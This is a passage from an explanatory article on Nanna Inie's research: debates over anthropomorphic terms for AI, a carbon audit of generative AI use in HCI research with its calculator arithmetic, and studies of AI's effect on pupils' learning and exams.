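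In June 2026 Bender and Inie published a vocabulary guide, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter that Bender writes with Alex Hanna and Decca Muldowney. The guide advises readers to notice human-like words, find alternatives, and make a habit of using them. Bender and Inie object to "tutor" and "co-creator" because such words describe what a developer might want to build, and devalue the people who work as tutors and co-creators. They propose "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" as a replacement for "AI agent", a term for software that carries out tasks with little supervision.

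These suggestions vary in quality. "The students used ChatGPT" is as short as the sentence it replaces, and clearer about who did what. "Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" needs explaining, and "unverified" is a judgment that may not be true of every agent. Replacing "artificial intelligence" may also confuse readers, since some in Inie's experiment thought "automatic pattern matching" was something else. A writer who follows the guide may still need to use the familiar term once.

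### The essay against the experiment

In the essay, Bender and Inie write that human-like language "promotes misplaced trust, over-reliance, and dehumanization". They do not discuss their own experiment, in which such language had no significant overall effect on trust. The claim and the result don't strictly contradict each other. People encounter this language every day for years, often in a chat window with a system that says "I", and the experiment tested neither long exposure nor chat. It also could only show whether trust increased, not whether it was misplaced, because that depends on how well a product works and the products in the experiment were invented.

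But these are only reasons the experiment might have missed an effect, not evidence that there is one. Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with higher competence than terms such as "decision support systems", but competence is only one part of trust. According to Glessmer, the *First Monday* article also cites a 2025 study in which human-likeness was a better predictor than trust of whether people adopted a technology. If that holds up, describing AI in human-like terms may affect what people use more than what they say they trust.

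Bender and Inie also warn in the essay that inaccurate descriptions are likely to do the most harm to vulnerable people. The experiment offers little support for this either, as a preference for human-like descriptions was not significantly associated with education, socio-economic status or computer knowledge. However, most participants rated their computer knowledge as average or better, so few of the people Bender and Inie worry about took part.

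Their argument from accuracy holds even if human-like descriptions don't affect trust. If a system has no intentions, "it lied" is false, even if no reader takes it literally. The argument from accountability is also partly independent of trust, because "the model creates realistic video" omits the people involved, whatever readers conclude from it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* gives the example of "hallucination", which people use for several different problems, including missing sources, unclear prompts and manipulated training data. Someone who wants to fix the problem, or find out who caused it, has to know which one it was.

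### The case for mental words

The best argument for describing AI in mental terms is that doing so helps people predict its behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this view for decades, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Someone playing against a chess computer can't work out its next move from its circuits, and working it out from the program would take far too long. Assuming that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and then asking what a good player would do, is much easier. Dennett held that the success of such predictions justified talk of beliefs and desires.

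Language models give this argument some support. *AnthroScore* (2024), a paper on measuring anthropomorphism in text, acknowledges that prompts that treat a model as a thinker, such as "think step by step", improve its performance on many tasks. The argument has also become stronger as the systems have improved. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, looks at the tasks a model can complete about half the time and measures how long they would take a skilled person. It has found that this length is growing rapidly. Anyone supervising a model on long tasks needs to anticipate what it will do when it meets an obstacle, and thinking "it is trying to make the tests pass" may be the quickest way. Results like these also make the essay's claim that the systems are likely to "under-deliver" look too general.

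Bender and Inie answer that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. This answers people who infer a mind from good results, but it is less effective against Dennett, who asked only whether the description predicts behavior. Bender and Inie come closer to answering him when they warn that metaphors, though helpful shortcuts, create an impression of understanding. The published version of *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) describes anthropomorphism as automatic and unconscious, even in people with technical expertise. If so, an engineer who adopts a metaphor for convenience may come to believe it.

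How much this matters probably depends on who is using the words. A programmer who says an agent is "trying" to pass a test can watch what it does next and stop using the word if the agent doesn't behave as expected. But a parent who buys an AI "tutor" may not find out for months whether the child has learned anything.

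## The carbon and cognitive costs of generative AI

Inie has measured the carbon emissions that HCI researchers cause by using generative AI, but she does not appear to have published measurements yet of what people lose by handing mental work to AI.

In *How CO2STLY Is CHI?* (2025), Inie, Jeanette Falk and the computer scientist Raghavendra Selvan audited research from CHI 2024, the main annual conference in HCI. They estimated that the CHI researchers' use of generative AI caused between 10,769.63 and 10,925.12 kg of CO2e, a unit that expresses all greenhouse gases as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. They compared this to driving a car more than 100,000 km. The CHI 2025 sustainability committee chose the paper as its winner for research with potential for sustainable impact.

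### How the audit worked

Inie, Falk and Selvan reviewed 282 papers in detail to find out how researchers had used generative AI. They sorted the uses by research phase, adapting an existing model of how HCI research proceeds:

| Research phase | Examples of use |
|---|---|
| Research planning | Searching the literature, designing a study |
| Prototyping and building | Writing code, adding a language model to a prototype |
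| Evaluation and user studies | Having participants try the prototype |
| Data collection | Transcribing recordings, simulating data from people |
| Analysis and synthesis | Analysing interviews, finding trends in data |
| Dissemination and communication | Improving a manuscript, making illustrations |
| Training and fine-tuning | Training a new model, adapting an existing one |

Researchers used generative AI most often for prototyping and user studies, but data collection and fine-tuning caused the most emissions. The number of prompts in a user study is limited by how much participants can type, whereas a researcher generating a dataset can run a model continuously.

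Few authors described their use of AI clearly enough for an exact calculation, so Inie and her co-authors reproduced some of the papers' AI use on their own hardware and measured the energy it took.

Inie, Falk and Selvan (2025), in *The HCI GenAI CO2ST Calculator*, turned this work into an online tool and explained the arithmetic. A researcher enters the type of model, the number of prompts or images, and their length or resolution. For a prototype, the researcher also enters the number of test runs and user interactions. Where people are unlikely to know a number, the calculator uses an average, such as 6,000 words for each article in a literature review. Two formulas then give the result:

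- *E* = *N* × *E*ₚ, where *N* is the number of uses and *E*ₚ is the energy for one use.
- *C* = 0.481 × *E*, where *C* is the footprint in kg of CO2e and 0.481 is the world average for a kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity.

To find *E*ₚ, the researchers ran openly available models on a computer with a single NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card and measured the energy used with Carbontracker, a program Selvan had helped create. These models stood in for commercial ones, whose energy use outsiders can't measure. Llama 3.1, for example, represented all models that turn text into text.

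If 50 participants in a user study each send 20 text prompts to a chatbot, they send 1,000 prompts in total. At 0.004685 kWh per prompt, the study uses 4.685 kWh and causes about 2.25 kg of CO2e emissions. By the audit's comparison, that is equivalent to driving a car about 20 km.

This example treats the value as kilowatt-hours, as the formula requires, although the paper's table gives measurements in watt-hours (Wh), a unit a thousand times smaller. The table is almost certainly mislabelled. It gives 0.001301 for generating one image. An RTX 3090 running at its full power of about 350 watts would use that many watt-hours in about a hundredth of a second. Using that many kilowatt-hours would take 13 seconds, which is a realistic time for generating an image.

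### How reliable the total is

The audit's upper estimate is only 1.4% higher than its lower one. That range is far too narrow to reflect how much is unknown outside the AI companies, and the method isn't precise enough to justify two decimal places.

Energy per prompt is probably the most uncertain assumption. Giudici and colleagues (2026) cite a Google report that puts one text prompt to Gemini at 0.24 Wh and 0.03 g of CO2e. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query in June 2025, but Joshi complains in *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact* that he gave no details of how the company had arrived at it. *Quantifying the Climate Risk of Generative AI* (2025) gives a much higher 2.4 to 2.9 Wh for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro. It attributes these figures to two studies from 2023, before Claude 3 existed, so at least the Claude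 3 figure can't be a measurement from either study.

| Source of the figure | Energy per text prompt | CO2e for 1,000 prompts, at 0.481 kg per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues, from their own hardware | 4.7 Wh | 2.25 kg |
| *Quantifying the Climate Risk of Generative AI*, from earlier studies | 2.4–2.9 Wh | 1.2–1.4 kg |
| OpenAI, for ChatGPT | 0.34 Wh | 0.16 kg |
| Google, for Gemini | 0.24 Wh | 0.12 kg |

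The calculator's energy figure is about 20 times Google's, probably partly because a data center processes many people's prompts together on efficient chips, while a single graphics card may handle one at a time. Answer length also matters, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The gap in emissions is even wider. Google's figures imply about 0.125 kg of CO2e per kWh, roughly a quarter of the world average, and by its accounting 1,000 prompts cause only 30 g.

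For text prompts to a large commercial service, the true figure may well be lower than Inie and her co-authors estimate, even though they call their estimates conservative (more likely too low than too high). Dividing the audit's total by 20 would still be wrong, because much of it comes from fine-tuning and other work that a figure for text prompts doesn't cover. These figures also go out of date quickly. Worland (2025), in *What To Know About Google's AI Climate Footprint*, reported that Google had already reduced the energy Gemini uses.

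The number of uses is the other large unknown, since so few authors reported it. The calculator covers only the energy for developing and running models, so including mining, the manufacture and disposal of hardware, and cooling water would raise the total.

*Toward a Sustainable Software Architecture Community* (2026), a similar audit, examined 108 papers from ICSA 2025, a conference on software architecture, and identified 26 that used generative AI. It put their combined emissions at 8.7 kg of CO2e, or about a third of a kilogram each, compared with about 38 kg for each paper in the CHI audit. None of the ICSA papers involved training a large model from scratch, and most researchers only ran existing ones. This may explain much of the difference, although the two teams also made their own assumptions about unreported use.

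Even if the CHI total is right, it is small for a conference of that size. CHI 2024 took place in Honolulu, and a return flight from Copenhagen emits very roughly two tonnes of CO2 per passenger, so five or six participants flying from Europe would have emitted as much. The audit's findings about the distribution of emissions and the poor reporting are more useful than the total, as neither depends on the exact figure.

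### What the authors recommend

Inie and her co-authors want researchers to estimate a study's carbon footprint before it begins, while they can still change the design, and to publish the estimate in the paper's ethics statement. This means recording which model they used, how often and at what resolution. Inie and her co-authors also suggest asking whether a very large dataset is necessary, writing better prompts so that fewer attempts fail, and teaching participants to do the same. They point out that general-purpose models can use orders of magnitude more energy than models built for one task, so choosing a smaller model might save more than any improvement in prompting.

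Better records would remove the uncertainty about the number of uses, but only the companies can resolve the uncertainty about the energy per use. Inie and her co-authors also hope the calculator will make researchers think about whether HCI research with generative AI is important and necessary. They hold the field partly responsible for the systems that others build because of its research.

In February 2026, Inie contributed to Danish press coverage of the general public's AI use, under a headline that translates as "Young people drop Google in favor of ChatGPT: It is costing the climate dearly". Such claims are often based on the International Energy Agency's estimate, cited in Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog*, that a ChatGPT query uses about ten times as much energy as a standard search. The agency assumed about 2.9 Wh for ChatGPT and 0.3 Wh for a search. If Altman's later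 figure is right, the two now use almost the same amount of energy.

Someone who asks ChatGPT 20 questions a day would cause about 10 kg of CO2e a year at 2.9 Wh per question, and just over 1 kg at 0.34 Wh. Neither is a large amount for one person. The engineer Shaolei Ren told Science News that the energy adds up when millions of people rely on chatbots for everyday tasks, which supports the headline better than one person's footprint does.

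### The cognitive cost

In her profile at the IT University of Copenhagen, Inie describes her current agenda as the cognitive cost of generative AI, meaning the harm and long-term risks of "outsourcing cognitively complex tasks" in knowledge-intensive and creative work. The agenda follows naturally from ATTiKA's premise that tools should make people smarter. Her biography for V2 Security, a Danish event where she spoke in 2025, mentions that people both extend and outsource their thinking with digital tools. People can use the same chatbot for either purpose.

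Her own data offer little evidence on the question. The survey remark about the "creative muscle" is one person's opinion. Her interviews with designers are more relevant, since some notes were worth making only for the sake of writing them. A program that wrote such notes for a designer would save time but defeat their purpose. This is an inference from a study that was not about generative AI. Testing it would mean comparing what people can do unaided after a period of working with or without the tool.

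The wording of the agenda is also a reason for some caution, because a researcher who looks specifically for adverse effects is more likely to find them than one who measures gains and losses together.

Inie's editorial work suggests similar interests. With Piotr Przybyła, Matthew Shardlow and Clara Colombatto, she edited the proceedings of the 2025 workshop on misunderstood, misguided and malicious use of language models. Misunderstood use is close to her research on trust, but her red-teaming study largely left out malicious users. Someone who lets a chatbot do an exercise meant to teach them something might count as a misguided user, though it isn't clear from the workshop's title what its organizers meant.

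### Exams and learning

In May 2026, Inie took part in the Danish debate about exams without AI, which are a natural test of cognitive cost because pupils have to show what they can do on their own. The IT University of Copenhagen lists a press contribution from 19 May about what to do now that pupils find it hard to manage without "the chat" in exams. It lists two more from 21 May under the headline "Artificial intelligence challenges exams: Experts warn of learning loss in upper-secondary school". Inie is interpreting other people's research when she comments on pupils' learning.

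Much of the debate is about cheating. *Elevers brug af AI i gymnasiet* (2026), a report by the Danish Evaluation Institute (EVA), covers what upper-secondary pupils consider cheating with AI, how common it is, and what worries them about the technology. Learning loss is a separate problem, because a pupil can use AI with the teacher's permission and still learn less. Banning AI in exams also doesn't stop pupils from using it to prepare for them.

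A 2026 study supports the concern about learning. David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Wu Yanhui followed 26,811 Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, about 80% of whom said they used AI models such as Doubao and DeepSeek. According to *Studie*, a Norwegian news item in Teknisk Ukeblad, AI users scored on average 18% higher on homework after six months, and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. But they scored 20% lower in exams than pupils who did not use AI.

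Pupils who used AI did almost as well in exams as non-users if they still spent about as long on their homework as other pupils. This suggests that the harm comes from skipping the work, as Inie's idea of outsourcing would predict. However, the researchers followed the pupils and did not decide who would use AI. More conscientious pupils may spend longer on homework and do better in exams whatever tools they have.

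Forskning.no's *Studenter som ikke brukte KI, presterte best på eksamen* (2026) reports a result from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology that students who did not use AI did best in exams. It also reports that grades were related to how students used AI as well as how much. This result has the same problem, because students who were already struggling may have turned to AI more often.

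Researchers at Middlebury College in the United States found that students who used a chatbot to learn about an unfamiliar topic did better on tests and still had an advantage a week later, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. A week is short compared with six months of homework, so the result does not rule out long-term harm to learning. But it counts against the idea that using a chatbot generally makes people learn less.

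The two studies are compatible, because the Middlebury students used AI to learn something and many of the Chinese pupils probably used it to finish their homework sooner. Schools might therefore gain more from changing how pupils use AI than from trying to keep it out. Inie's university has begun practical work on this. In 2026 it announced, in *Fem millioner kroner til nyt forskningsprojekt*, a five-million-kroner project with the University of Southern Denmark to develop and test new forms of teaching and examination, which the Novo Nordisk Foundation funds. Inie's colleague Claus Brabrand is pictured with the announcement and is probably involved, but it is not clear whether Inie is.

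None of these studies covers experienced professionals, such as designers and programmers, who are at the center of Inie's agenda. Pupils may fail to acquire a skill, while professionals may lose one they already have if they stop practicing it. Professionals also rarely sit exams, so the loss could go unnoticed as long as the tool keeps working.
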